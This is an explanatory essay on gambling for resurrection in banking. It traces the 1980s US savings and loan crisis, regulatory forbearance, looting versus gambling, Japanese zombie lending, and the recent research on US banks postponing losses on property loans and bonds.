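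More than $120 billion of net new money flowed into thrifts in 1983 and 1984. When Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, failed in March 1984, large certificates of deposit made up over 90 percent of what it owed. Empire and other Texas thrifts had attracted these deposits by paying about one percentage point more than commercial banks. The Bank Board tried to restrict brokered deposits at weak, fast-growing thrifts, but the courts ruled that it lacked the authority, and Congress declined to grant it.

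Thrifts could also borrow from the twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which they owned. These banks raised money on the credit of the US government and lent it to thrifts, which could therefore borrow on nearly the same terms as the government. The banks' new loans to thrifts equalled less than a quarter of the thrifts' new mortgage lending before 1980 and over half afterwards. One former official remembered the increase as a deliberate effort to keep thrifts going when deposits fell, though Starbuck and Pant find that the total thrifts owed the banks had grown fairly steadily since 1947.

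Savers eventually became nervous about the insurer itself, but the result was mostly higher interest rates. By 1987 even sound banks and thrifts in Texas were paying at least half a percentage point extra to keep their deposits. In 1988 the regional bank in Dallas began a program to replace the expensive deposits of insolvent thrifts with cheaper ones gathered by solvent thrifts.

### Why regulators waited

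The FSLIC couldn't afford to close the insolvent thrifts. A federal commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, assuming their debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent. That was roughly four times the FSLIC's reserves of $6.3 billion. Garcia explains that even this figure was overstated, because about $0.6 billion of it was premiums that thrifts had paid in advance and still counted as their own assets. When auditors made the FSLIC write off this part in 1986, the thrifts' net worth fell by the same amount.

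Congress could have supplied the money, but the Reagan administration firmly opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public with mass closures. It urged the Bank Board to use notes and other forms of forbearance, which did not immediately add to the federal deficit.

The Bank Board was also poorly equipped to find out what was happening inside thrifts. Its examiners earned an average of $24,775 in 1984, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and the industry regularly hired away the experienced ones. Examiners reported to Washington, while the supervisors who could act on their findings worked for the regional banks that the thrifts owned. Until 1987, examiners couldn't make a thrift promptly set aside money for loans that looked unlikely to be repaid.

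Romer and Weingast report that examination and supervision staff fell from 1,379 in 1982 to 1,337 in 1984, while the industry's assets grew by more than 40 percent. The Bank Board asked for a much larger budget for 1985. The White House budget office refused, so the Bank Board moved its examiners to the regional banks, whose budgets that office did not control. By 1986 it had 2,986 staff.

Romer and Weingast think Congress was the main source of forbearance between 1985 and 1987. Nearly every member had thrifts in their district, and the troubled ones asked for more time. Healthy thrifts had to compete with the insolvent ones for deposits, but they didn't demand a cleanup because they expected to pay for it through higher insurance premiums. A fund large enough to cover all the likely losses would have taken most of their profits, so they favored a modest one of around $5 billion. Taxpayers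 had the most to lose, but few were following the issue.

In October 1985 the Bank Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, told Congress that the FSLIC needed about $15 billion. Nearly two years later Congress let the FSLIC borrow $10.8 billion, with no more than $3.75 billion in any one year. The GAO had already concluded in May 1987 that forbearance was unavoidable because the FSLIC couldn't absorb the cost of closing or merging the ailing thrifts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outlook Grim for Recovery of 445 Ailing S&Ls*.

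### Kane's case that the insurers were gambling too

Officials were slow to admit that they lacked money, and the shortage itself doesn't explain the delay. Kane argues that they were making the same kind of bet as the thrifts, with their careers at stake and taxpayers covering the losses.

In Kane's model, officials know that their insurance fund is insolvent and can either say so or cover it up. A cover-up may last until they have moved on to a better job, which Kane calls a clean getaway, or the fund may collapse while they are still in charge. Kane's illustration uses values in the ratio 6 to 3 to 2: an official's future career is worth 6 after a clean getaway, 3 after an honest admission and 2 after a collapse. If *p* is the probability of getting away, a self-interested official covers up when

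6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 3,

which means whenever *p* is above one quarter. So the cover-up can be the better choice for the official even when a collapse is more than twice as likely as an escape. It is a bad choice for taxpayers, because the hidden losses keep growing.

The evidence comes from the state-sponsored insurance funds in Ohio and Maryland, both of which failed in 1985. In February 1983 an Ohio examiner, Sylvester Hentschel, held back a report on Home State Savings Bank so that an incoming superintendent would see it. His covering memo warned of a "veritable time-bomb". Home State had borrowed $84 million from the securities firm E.S.M. and put up collateral that had cost $209 million. If E.S.M. couldn't return the collateral, Home State could lose up to $125 million. Its net worth was under $12 million, and the entire Ohio insurance fund had about $65 million. Home State's debts,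 excluding deposits, still grew from $86 million at the end of 1982 to $607 million six months later.

In August 1984, the staff of Maryland's insurance fund recommended that the fund's board order Old Court, a fast-growing thrift, to stop making new construction and land loans. A committee unanimously backed an order in December, and the board agreed to it in February 1985 but never issued it. In March, the fund's officials persuaded the state administration to have a disclosure bill withdrawn. The bill would have required thrifts to say in their advertisements that the state did not fully back them. Old Court was still advertising its high interest rates on the radio in May, days before the state took it over.

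These records show that officials knew and delayed, but not why they delayed, and the career values in the model are only illustrative. Ohio and Maryland were also unusually bad cases, with fraud at the thrifts in both states. In North Carolina, the managers of a similar fund strengthened it, told members to apply immediately for federal insurance, and wound the fund down in an orderly way. That fits Kane's account reasonably well, since their fund had plenty of capital and they had little to hide.

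For the federal insurer, Kane relies more on the parallel with the states. Gray's behavior in 1985 gives that parallel some support. In July, Bank Board economists estimated that dealing with the insolvent thrifts would cost over $15 billion, and Gray told a Senate committee that this was a very unlikely worst case. Three months later he was asking for about that much. Romer and Weingast think he changed his position largely because people at the agency realized that the fund was going broke and that Gray and the agency would be blamed. In Kane's terms, the chance of a clean getaway had fallen. But an honest official who had been too optimistic might have done the same.

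### The case for waiting

In 1982 it was reasonable to expect that lower interest rates would rescue many thrifts. Garcia explains that a fall in rates would quickly reduce what thrifts paid on deposits, while their old mortgages kept earning the same interest. It would also raise the value of those mortgages, so even the thrifts that failed would cost the insurer less. Closing hundreds of thrifts at once would have locked in losses near their peak.

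Interest rates did fall, and the industry made $1.9 billion in 1983. Of the thrifts that were insolvent under standard accounting in 1982, 65 (29 percent) were open and solvent again by the end of 1986. But the number of insolvent thrifts doubled to 434 by the end of 1984, when the interest-rate crisis was over. The lenient accounting made this easy to miss. Internal memos show that the Reagan administration took comfort from the industry's reported profits for 1984, and it discovered only later how misleading they were.

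*Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* tested the charge of regulatory gambling with hindsight, and found that waiting cost significantly more than prompt closure would have. This counts against the policy but doesn't prove it was unreasonable at the time, because a sensible bet can also lose. The mutual savings banks offer a better comparison. They had the same mismatch between old mortgages and new deposits, but the FDIC insured them and had enough money to close the worst of them. It gave some of the others time as well, but restricted their growth and made less use of accounting tricks. Some later failed anyway, at a small fraction of the thrifts' cost. The FDIC history is not a neutral source on this, but the federal commission also credited those restrictions. The thrifts got extra time without such restrictions, along with new lending powers and almost unlimited access to insured deposits.

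## What the thrifts did with the money, and how much of it was gambling

The thrifts grew fast and put much of the new money into property development. According to the FDIC history, their assets rose 56 percent, from $686 billion at the end of 1982 to $1,068 billion at the end of 1985, while banks grew by about 24 percent. Mortgages fell from 78 percent of thrifts' assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986.

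The thrifts that later failed grew especially fast. As a group, they more than doubled their assets between 1982 and 1985, according to *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson 1993). American Diversified Savings Bank in Lodi, California, grew from $11 million to $978 million in assets in those years and eventually cost the government $798 million.

Some of this growth was gambling for resurrection. In *Lessons from the Savings and Loan Debacle*, England (1992) imagines a fifty-year-old who runs the thrift his father opened and has watched helplessly as its capital disappeared. He is honest, but cautious lending won't make the thrift solvent again, so he looks for loans with higher potential returns in lines of business he doesn't know. England thinks most thrift executives set out to restore their firms to health.

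Other owners had no past losses to win back. Regulators granted nearly 500 new thrift charters between 1980 and 1986, and the newcomers to the industry included dentists and property developers. A new thrift started out solvent, so if its owner made reckless loans, the attraction was cheap insured money.

### How a development loan worked

Thrifts bought into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC history concludes that high-risk acquisition, development and construction loans were probably the main cause of failures after 1982. These loans gave developers the money to buy land, prepare it and build on it. A thrift could lend the full appraised value of a project, so the developer often put in no money. Many of the loans were also nonrecourse, so if the project failed, the thrift could take the property but couldn't pursue the developer for the rest of the debt.

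In the FDIC history's example, a developer wants to borrow $1 million for two years. The thrift adds its $40,000 fee and $240,000 of interest to the loan, which becomes $1.28 million, and pays itself out of the extra $280,000. The loan can't fall into arrears during those two years because the thrift is making the payments, and the thrift reports income throughout.

Suppose the thrift raised the $1 million from depositors at 10 percent a year (an invented rate). After two years it owes them $1.21 million. What it gets back depends on the price of the finished property:

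| Property sells for | Thrift collects | Thrift owes depositors | Thrift's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500,000 | $1,280,000 | $1,210,000 | +$70,000 |
| $1,280,000 | $1,280,000 | $1,210,000 | +$70,000 |
| $800,000 | $800,000 | $1,210,000 | −$410,000 |

In every row, the thrift has already reported the $70,000 as profit. If the price in a bad market is $800,000, the loan needs about an 85 percent chance of success to break even on average. The owner of an insolvent thrift could accept much worse odds, because the insurer would bear the $410,000 loss.

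A single loan of this kind would do little to rescue a thrift because the gain is so small. A thrift that was $5 million short would need more than 70 of them, even ignoring wages and the interest on its existing shortfall, which is one reason to grow. If the projects were all in the same city, they would tend to succeed or fail together, making the portfolio one large bet on local property prices. Thrifts could increase their possible gain by taking a share in the project.

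Growth also hid losses. A thrift that made more loans each year collected more fees, which could cover the first losses on its older loans. Among the fastest-growing thrifts, loan fees made up nearly all of net income in 1983 and 1984.

### Oil prices, tax changes and empty offices

Betting on property in the Southwest was not obviously foolish in the early 1980s. Investors expected high oil prices to keep the region growing, and a 1981 tax law made commercial buildings more attractive to own. But oil prices roughly halved in 1986, and a tax law that year tightened the rules on depreciation and property losses. Ely argues in *Savings and Loan Crisis* that the 1981 law caused too much building and the 1986 law cut the value of much of what developers had built.

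The number of thrifts that were insolvent even under the Bank Board's lenient accounting rose from 71 at the end of 1984 to 225 two years later. The FDIC history attributes the rise largely to the southwestern slump. In 1987, borrowers were behind on 29 percent of Texas thrifts' real estate loans, but 13 percent of such loans at the more tightly regulated Texas commercial banks were also in trouble. Even a fairly careful lender would therefore have suffered some of the thrifts' losses.

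Oil doesn't explain everything, though. Akerlof and Romer compare Houston, where energy firms occupied 45 percent of office space, with Dallas/Fort Worth, where they occupied 10.5 percent:

| | Houston | Dallas/Fort Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Offices empty, 1983 | 20% | 20% |
| Office construction, 1983 (million sq ft) | 29.2 | 14.9 |
| Office construction, 1985 (million sq ft, estimated) | 3.5 | 20.0 |
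| Offices empty, 1986 | 32% | 32% |

Houston's developers nearly stopped building in response to the empty offices, while those in Dallas built more. Wayne Swearingen, a Dallas property executive, complained in June 1985 that developers had empty buildings and "the lenders are giving them money to start another one." Akerlof and Romer suggest that honest developers made the overbuilding worse because they saw land prices rising and assumed that somebody knew of a good reason.

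### Looting as a rival explanation

Akerlof and Romer doubt that gambling explains how the worst thrifts behaved. They think many of the owners were looting their thrifts and could profit even if the thrifts' investments failed.

Their condition for looting compares two amounts. *V* is the true value of the thrift to its owner if it is run well. *M* is the most the owner can take out of it, minus the expected cost of being sued or prosecuted. The owner does best by running the thrift properly if *M* is less than *V*, and by taking *M* and letting the thrift fail if *M* is greater. The model has no uncertainty, so the owner is not gambling in either case.

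For example, suppose a thrift has assets of $100 million and true equity of $3 million, which is also the minimum that regulators require. *V* is $3 million. The owner moves all the assets into development loans that will report a profit of $8 million this year and eventually lose $25 million. Reported equity rises to $11 million, so the owner can take out $8 million and still appear to meet the minimum. *M* is therefore $8 million. The owner ends up $5 million better off than by running the thrift honestly, and the insurer has to find $30 million:

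3 − 8 − 25 = −30.

If proper accounting had limited the payout to $2 million, the owner would still have had $1 million in the thrift and a reason to want the loans repaid.

Inflated accounts make looting easier because they raise *M* without raising *V*. Supervisory goodwill worked this way. In Akerlof and Romer's example, a buyer takes over a thrift whose debts exceed its assets by $800 million. The buyer loses $80 million a year in real income, yet the goodwill rules let it report enough paper profit to pay out an extra $43 million a year for seven years.

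An owner who is gambling wants the thrift to survive and so has reason to avoid bad loans and waste, while a looter needs the loans to look profitable only until he has taken the money out. Akerlof and Romer observe that many failed thrifts kept no proper loan records, didn't check what applicants told them, and sometimes didn't even have borrowers fill out an application. They think nobody who hoped to make a profit would lend like that.

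Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets in 1981 to more than $300 million in 1983. Thrift owners and developers working together sold land back and forth at rising prices, and a friendly appraiser used those prices to value similar plots. Empire then lent more than the land was worth. Regulations limited how much it could lend to any one borrower, so it kept needing new "developers" and eventually paid finder's fees to people who brought them in.

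### Lincoln Savings, from purchase to closure

Lincoln Savings in California shows how little an owner had to put up. American Continental Corporation, which Charles Keating controlled, bought Lincoln in 1984 for $56 million. The investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert arranged the financing. Through its trader Michael Milken, Drexel dominated the market in junk bonds, which are bonds issued by companies with low credit ratings.

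Over the next five years, Lincoln bought $2.7 billion of junk bonds. Akerlof and Romer calculate that, at a 3 percent commission, Drexel's income from those sales would have more than covered the price of the thrift, so Drexel could have given Keating the $56 million and still made money. The government later alleged in a lawsuit that Keating and the heads of two other thrifts had traded junk bonds at the bidding of Milken's group and shared in the proceeds. The suit ended in a $1.3 billion settlement.

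Lincoln's failure cost the government $2.8 billion, about 50 times what American Continental had paid for the thrift. Junk bonds can't account for all of that, since Lincoln had spent less than $2.8 billion on them. They mattered much less across the industry. Ely reports that they made up only 1.2 percent of thrifts' financial assets and were among the more profitable things thrifts owned.

### How much was looting?

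Ely estimates that crime accounted for $5 billion, or 3 percent, of the cost of the bailout. Thomson puts the share at about 10 percent, and England at between 3 and 10 percent. Akerlof and Romer instead add up the whole cost of the thrifts that investigators most strongly suspected of fraud, and get $54 billion.

These figures measure different things. A looter can destroy far more than they take. In the example above, the owner took $8 million and the insurer lost $30 million. And some looting was legal. But $54 billion is too high a measure of looting, because a suspect thrift could also have old losses from high interest rates, or honest loans that failed when property prices fell.

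Two economists made further objections in comments published with the paper. Robert Hall noted that it has much more evidence of inflated profits than of owners getting rich. Its account of Empire, for instance, doesn't cover what the owners took out. Hall thought managers might just have been caught up in a frenzy of bad lending. Gregory Mankiw argued that gambling and looting complement each other, since an owner who hopes the bet will succeed but knows it might fail has good reason to take money out as well. He also asked whether the Texas thrift owners would have been credited with foresight if the price of oil had doubled in 1986.

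Mankiw's point weakens the evidence from missing files. A big enough rise in land prices would have rescued badly documented loans too, and according to the FDIC history, few thrifts had the expertise for this kind of lending. Missing files are therefore consistent with either careless gambling or incompetence. Empire's land trades are much harder to explain as incompetence.

### Testing whether owners drove the risk

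Researchers can test the role of incentives by comparing stock thrifts with mutual thrifts. Both had the same federal insurer. Stock thrifts had shareholders, who kept the profits and had limited liability. Mutual thrifts legally belonged to their depositors, so they had no separate shareholders who could gain at the expense of the depositors or the insurer. If limited liability and deposit insurance encouraged risk-taking, stock thrifts should have taken more risk.

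Akerlof and Romer report an early result from Benjamin Esty that 26.8 percent of stock thrifts failed between 1983 and 1988, compared with 8.1 percent of mutuals. In *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, Esty (1997) found that stock thrifts had more variable profits from 1982 to 1988. He also found that when mutuals converted to stock ownership, the conversion was associated with riskier assets and more variable profits. This helps rule out the possibility that the two groups had always been different, though a mutual may have converted because its managers already wanted to expand.

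A companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997), follows two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after converting to stock ownership. It made large payments to its controlling shareholders before it failed, which fits Mankiw's suggestion that the same owners might both gamble and loot.

Share prices support the option theory more directly. Between July 1984 and December 1989, shareholders in failing thrifts with little capital earned higher returns when their thrifts added commercial mortgages, development loans or investments in subsidiaries. Similar changes made little difference at well-capitalized thrifts. If investors had thought these were just good investments, shareholders in the stronger thrifts should have gained as well.

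The end of government rescues in 1989 provided another test. Until then, the FSLIC had often given failed thrifts money to stay open. Its replacement could at first only sell or close them. Sharma's *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* compares how stock and mutual thrifts changed their assets after the switch. Stock thrifts moved further into relatively safe securities and cut back on loans for apartment buildings. Sharma estimates that if rescues had still been available, they would have held $4.5 billion less in securities and lent $2.14 billion more. Stock thrifts also modestly increased their construction and land loans relative to mutuals, which complicates the result somewhat.

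The gap between mutual and stock thrifts reappeared a generation later. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, found that small mutual thrifts failed much less often than small stock thrifts in 2007–13, even after allowing for local economic conditions. Construction and land development was the only type of lending in which a heavy concentration predicted failure.

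### What the delay cost

In *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, DeGennaro and Thomson studied the 952 thrifts that fell short of capital standards at the end of 1979 and were still independent a year later. They estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and debts, and calculated that dealing with all 952 in 1980 would have cost $8.4 billion. By July 1992, regulators had closed 361 of them directly, at a cost of $49.7 billion. Discounted back to 1980 at the interest rate on government debt, that is $20.3 billion, more than twice the cost of acting promptly.

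The sample includes thrifts that recovered, so the comparison is fairer than one that looks only at failures. But the extra cost isn't a measure of gambling, because closing a thrift in 1980 would also have avoided the losses on its old mortgages when interest rates peaked in 1981. Even a cautiously run thrift would have suffered those losses.

The best-known comparison is between the $25 billion that it might have cost to close the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 and the final bill of about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. The $135 billion difference includes several other costs besides those of letting thrifts gamble.

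The $25 billion estimate may be too low. It is based on an assumed shortfall of 10 percent, and a 20 percent shortfall would roughly double it. It also covers only thrifts that were already insolvent in early 1983, while the final bill includes the cost of some that were still solvent then or didn't yet exist.

The two figures are also in dollars of different years. Ely attributes over half of the losses to compound interest on earlier losses. Even if the government had borrowed $25 billion in 1983 instead of waiting, it would have had to pay much of that interest. At the Treasury bill rates that Akerlof and Romer use, $25 billion in 1982 would have grown to about $54 billion by 1993.

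Akerlof and Romer also estimate that the crisis would have cost just under $60 billion in 1993 terms if every thrift had lost money at the same rate as the mutuals. The actual cost was $140 billion for the failures in their data. The difference of about $80 billion is a rough estimate of the cost of everything that stock thrifts did differently, including gambling and looting, but also inexperienced lending and greater exposure to the property slump. Hall's objection also applies here, since incompetent managers under lax supervision could have produced much of the gap.

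## How zombie banks postpone their losses

The thrifts of the 1980s gambled by making new loans. A bank can also gamble on its existing loans by keeping a loss out of its accounts and hoping that the borrower or the market recovers in time.

### Lending a borrower the interest

A hypothetical bank has $6 million in capital and has lent $10 million to a construction firm that can no longer pay. If the bank called in the loan today, it would recover $3 million, and the $7 million loss would reduce its capital to −$1 million.

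Instead, the bank lends the firm another 0.3, which is a year's interest at 3 percent, and the firm hands the 0.3 straight back. The bank has received no cash overall, but the loan is up to date. Ignoring the bank's own costs, its books show:

| | Bank calls in the loan | Bank lends the interest |
|---|---|---|
| Net cash from the firm | 3 | 0 |
| Profit or loss reported on the loan | −7 | +0.3 |
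| Loan still on the books | 0 | 10.3 |
| Reported capital | −1 | 6.3 |

This is evergreening, which means lending more to a failing borrower to avoid recording a loss on the old loan. The bank can do it again next year, when the interest will be slightly higher. After five years the firm owes about 11.6, and the bank has reported a profit on the loan every year.

Whether this is a gamble for resurrection depends on the firm's chances of recovery. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the firm recovers within a year and repays the 10.3. Otherwise it keeps losing money, and the bank recovers only 2. Waiting then brings in 2.83 on average, less than the 3 available today. But the bank's owners get nothing if it calls in the loan, and a 10 percent chance of capital worth 6.3 if it waits. So they wait, at the expense of the bank's creditors or its insurer.

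If the firm's chance of recovery were 20 percent, waiting would bring in 3.66 on average, and a careful lender with plenty of capital would wait too. The break-even point is about 12 percent. The paperwork looks the same whether the chance is above or below that point, so evergreening is hard to identify from outside. Researchers have to infer the odds from which borrowers get more time, what the bank asks for in return, and how the loans turn out.

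### Japan in the 1990s

Japanese share prices fell by about 60 percent in the three years after their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the decade after 1992. These declines wiped out much of the value of the collateral behind bank loans. Regulators mostly left the banks alone, but the banks still had to meet, or appear to meet, international minimum standards for capital.

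*Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) explains how the rules on reserves gave banks a reason to delay recognizing losses. A bank usually had to set aside 70 percent of a loan's value if it classed the loan as "at risk", but at most 15 percent if it restructured the loan instead. For the loan of 10 in the example, classing it as at risk would require a reserve of 7 and leave the bank with capital of −1. Restructuring it would require at most 1.5 and leave capital of at least 4.5.

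New loans were only one way to keep a borrower going. Caballero and colleagues searched Japanese business newspapers from 1990 to 2004 and found 120 rescues described in enough detail to classify. Banks forgave debt in 44, cut the interest in 36 and made new loans in 19.

In *Unnatural Selection*, a draft of an article published in 2005, Peek and Rosengren (2003) studied which borrowers got more credit. They matched companies listed in Tokyo with each of their lenders from 1993 to 1999, which gave them about 96,600 yearly observations of bank-borrower pairs. They then estimated how the odds that a bank increased its lending to a firm depended on the firm's health, the bank's capital and the ties between the two.

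Weaker firms were more likely to get more credit. Each percentage point off a firm's return on assets raised the odds by about 5 percent. Banks close to their minimum capital ratio were also more inclined to lend, mainly to weak firms. For a firm with average profits, liquid assets and sales growth, the coefficients imply that a bank less than one percentage point above its minimum had only about 8 percent higher odds of lending more than a bank with a comfortable margin. For a firm one standard deviation worse on both profits and liquid assets, the gap was about 28 percent. (The statistical evidence for this extra tilt toward weak firms is thinner than for the general pattern.)

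Between 1996 and 1998, when a firm's total loans increased, its share price did about 2.4 percent worse over the following year than it otherwise would have. When the increase came from the firm's main bank, the lender with primary responsibility for monitoring it, the shortfall was over 3 percent. This suggests that these banks were not lending because they knew something good about their struggling customers, since the customers' shares should then have done well.

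The link between low profits and more credit was strongest for main banks. It was weak and statistically insignificant for insurers and other nonbank lenders outside the firm's *keiretsu* (its group of affiliated companies). Those lenders had the least reason to support a failing firm. If the weak firms had been good risks, these lenders should have lent to them too.

The evidence is strong that banks lent to protect their reported capital, but weaker that their owners wanted to make a bet that was unlikely to pay off, as in the worked example. Banks' lending depended on how close their reported capital was to the minimum. A bank's share price, which should reflect its true health better than its accounts, had no significant effect. The government was also pressing banks to support troubled firms, and government-controlled banks favored weak borrowers too.

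Either way, the lending harmed other companies. Caballero and colleagues use "zombie" for the borrowers, which they identify by subsidized credit. For each listed firm, they calculated the least interest it could plausibly have paid, using the best rates available to top-quality borrowers. They classified a firm as a zombie if it paid less than that. They did not use profits as a criterion, because an industry full of firms chosen for being unprofitable would look unhealthy by definition.

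By the early 2000s, about 30 percent of the listed firms that Caballero and colleagues studied were zombies, and they held about 15 percent of the assets. Both shares had been much lower in the 1980s. The zombies kept workers whom better firms could have hired, and their output held down prices. Healthy firms in the same industries invested less and added fewer jobs as the share of zombies rose. The researchers estimate that investment was 4 to 36 percent a year lower, depending on the industry, than if the share of zombies had stayed at its historical average.

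Their measure would miss the bank in the worked example, because the construction firm pays a normal rate of interest with borrowed money. It could therefore have missed a lot of evergreening. A subsidized loan may also sometimes be a sensible way to save a viable firm, so not every firm it counted as a zombie was beyond saving.

### Extend and pretend

Crosignani and Prazad (2024), in *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market*, consider zombie lending to be as well documented in Europe after the sovereign debt crisis as in Japan, citing work by Acharya and colleagues. They look for it in American commercial property, where remote work had emptied offices and higher interest rates had reduced the value of buildings.

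A commercial mortgage usually leaves a large sum to repay at the end of its term. If the owner can't sell the building or refinance, the bank can foreclose or give the owner more time. Bankers call it "extend and pretend" when a bank gives extra time only to avoid admitting a loss.

Crosignani and Prazad used supervisory data from 22 large banks for 2020 to 2023. They counted a loan as distressed if the building earned less, after operating expenses, than when the bank made the loan. They then compared distressed loans from weakly capitalized banks with those from strongly capitalized banks, matching loans on the same type of property in the same zip code with similar income, occupancy and interest rates. They measured capital after deducting the banks' unrecorded losses on bonds.

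| Distressed loans | Average | Difference at weak banks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own estimate of the chance of default | 4.8% | −0.9 |
| Actual defaults | 1.8% | −0.5 |
| Extensions | 2.2% | +0.2 |

The lower default estimates and the lower default rate could mean that the weak banks had made safer loans, in ways the controls didn't capture. A second test deals with this better by comparing loans from several banks to the same real estate investment trust, a company that owns a portfolio of buildings. When a trust's shares had fallen a lot, weakly capitalized banks estimated a lower chance that it would default than stronger banks did. Since the borrower is the same, this is fairly good evidence that the weak banks were pretending.

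In *Pretend or Amend?*, Glancy (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. He argues that a bank trying to hide a loss has to offer easy terms, because the owner of a nearly worthless building will walk away if the bank asks for much. If the building is sound and the owner only needs time to find a buyer, the bank can ask for part of the loan back in return for an extension. If banks were extending and pretending after 2022, Glancy expected to find more extensions, with more of them going to the weakest loans, on easier terms and with worse repayment later.

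None of this happened at the large banks he studied. They extended about half of maturing loans by value between 2023 and 2025, compared with a typical share in the mid-40s before the pandemic. Loans on buildings with low income relative to the debt became about 7 percentage points less likely to get an extension. On average, borrowers who got one repaid an extra 2.5 percent of the balance compared with before the pandemic. Relative to other loans, the extended loans later did slightly better than those extended before the pandemic. The main exception was large offices, where extensions rose by 3 percentage points, but that estimate is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

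The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. An increase of 0.2 percentage points in extensions at the weaker banks could easily go unnoticed in the total for all large banks, and Glancy accepts that some banks may have extended loans to protect their capital. When he compared banks by capital, he found no sign of leniency at the weaker ones, but he had few banks to compare and used regulatory capital, which for most banks leaves out the bond losses that Crosignani and Prazad deducted.

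The June 2026 revision of *Extend-and-Pretend in the U.S. CRE Market* still finds that weak banks extended distressed loans to preserve capital. Its abstract no longer includes the 2024 estimate that the practice had cut new commercial mortgage lending by about 5 percent. Glancy's evidence on loan terms and repayment makes it unlikely that large banks as a group were gambling on property. Neither study establishes whether small banks were, since small banks don't have to supply the data the studies use.

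### Bonds held to maturity

Banks can also postpone losses on bonds. In 2022 those losses were large because rising interest rates had cut the value of the bonds, as they had once cut the value of the thrifts' mortgages. A ten-year government bond bought for 100 might have been worth 80.

American accounting rules give the bank two main ways to record the bond. If the bank classes it as available for sale, the balance sheet shows 80 and equity falls by 20, although most banks are allowed to leave that loss out of their regulatory capital. If the bank says it intends to hold the bond to maturity, and is able to, it can class the bond as held to maturity. The balance sheet then still shows 100, and the market value appears in a footnote. If the bank sells such a bond early, it usually can no longer use this treatment for the rest of its portfolio.

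The treatment has a reasonable basis, because the government, unlike the construction firm, will repay the 100. A bank whose depositors accept very little interest can hold the bond for ten years and avoid a loss. But if the depositors leave, the bank has to sell at 80. The rule therefore depends on the bank's *ability* to hold the bond, which is most doubtful when its deposits are large, uninsured and likely to be withdrawn quickly.

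In *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024, revised June 2025), Granja, Jiang and colleagues found that American banks moved nearly $1 trillion of bonds from available for sale to held to maturity during 2021 and 2022. Banks don't have to mark down bonds in the second category when interest rates rise. They estimate that the move kept $175 billion of losses off the balance sheets, about a sixth of the core capital of the banks that did it. At more than a tenth of those banks, the avoided losses exceeded half of their capital.

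Over 10 percent of banks that got more than half their funding from uninsured deposits reclassified bonds, compared with only 1 percent of banks that got less than a fifth of their funding that way. Weakly capitalized banks were also more likely to reclassify bonds. But strong banks did it too, and JPMorgan Chase alone accounted for almost half of the $220 billion in bonds that banks reclassified in 2021. Reclassifying a bond is therefore poor evidence of a gamble by itself, since it changes the accounts but not the risk.

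### The hedges that banks dropped

A bank that wants to keep its bonds can still protect itself with an interest rate swap, in which it pays another party a fixed rate and receives one that moves with the market. If rates rise, the swap gains value and offsets some of the loss on the bonds.

Few American banks had hedged much against rising interest rates. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks*, calculated that swaps covered about 6 percent of American banks' assets at the end of 2021. During 2022, the banks that relied most on uninsured deposits sold or reduced their hedges. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had hedged about 12 percent of its securities at the end of 2021 and only 0.4 percent a year later. As a result, a further rise of one percentage point in interest rates would have cut the value of its assets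 by about 5.6 percent, up from 3.7 percent a year earlier.

Jiang and colleagues call this "reminiscent of classic gambling for resurrection". The deposit insurer and other creditors would bear much of the loss if rates kept rising. Unlike the bets in earlier sections, a swap sold at its market price is roughly a fair bet before counting the cost of a possible bank failure, so the owners would gain mainly from the wider spread of outcomes.

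The banks may instead have sold their swaps to report a profit, since the swaps had gained value as rates rose. A manager who cared only about that year's earnings might have done the same at a sound bank. The link with fragile funding suggests that this isn't the full explanation, but it doesn't show what the managers were thinking. Granja and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, write in the 2025 revision that they "speculate" that some vulnerable banks were gambling.

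The revision also changes one of the results. In the 2023 version, the banks whose assets were most exposed to rising rates appeared to have slightly increased their use of swaps. In the revision, which measures exposure by holdings of long-term securities, the most exposed banks reduced their use. The result for banks with fragile funding is the same in both versions, so it is safer to rely on.

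*Underwater* (Fuster, Paligorova and Vickery, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains most of the banks' behavior without assuming that they gambled. The study tracks individual bonds at banks with at least $100 billion in assets. About 60 percent of these banks' securities were mortgage bonds and other bonds that borrowers can repay early. When rates rise, homeowners stop refinancing, so mortgage bonds last longer and become more sensitive to further rate increases, which means a bank could end up with more risk without doing anything.

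The large banks did respond where it was easy, in their new bond purchases. They cut these from around 20 percent of the portfolio per quarter in 2021 to 3 or 4 percent over most of 2022 and 2023, and they bought bonds that were less sensitive to interest rates. A bank that wanted to bet on falling rates would probably not have done this. The increase in a bank's risk also depended closely on which bonds it already held in 2019, before anyone could have been gambling on the events of 2022.

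The banks rarely sold bonds at a loss. They were three to four times as likely to sell a bond trading at its book value as one trading below it, and eight to nine times as likely to sell one trading above it. About half of the banks had no hedges that qualified for favorable accounting treatment, and this hardly changed from quarter to quarter, which suggests that a qualifying hedging program is costly to set up. Mortgage bonds were also harder to hedge under the accounting rules than government bonds, and bonds held to maturity didn't qualify.

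Granja and colleagues doubt that the last of these rules mattered much. Banks that classed more of their bonds as held to maturity hedged no less than others. On average, large listed banks had hedged less than half of the bonds that did qualify, so most had room to hedge more. Fuster and colleagues reply, in effect, that this average is misleading, because many of the qualifying bonds were mortgage bonds that banks found hard to hedge. About 30 percent of the banks that hedged at all were close to the limit set by their holdings of qualifying government bonds.

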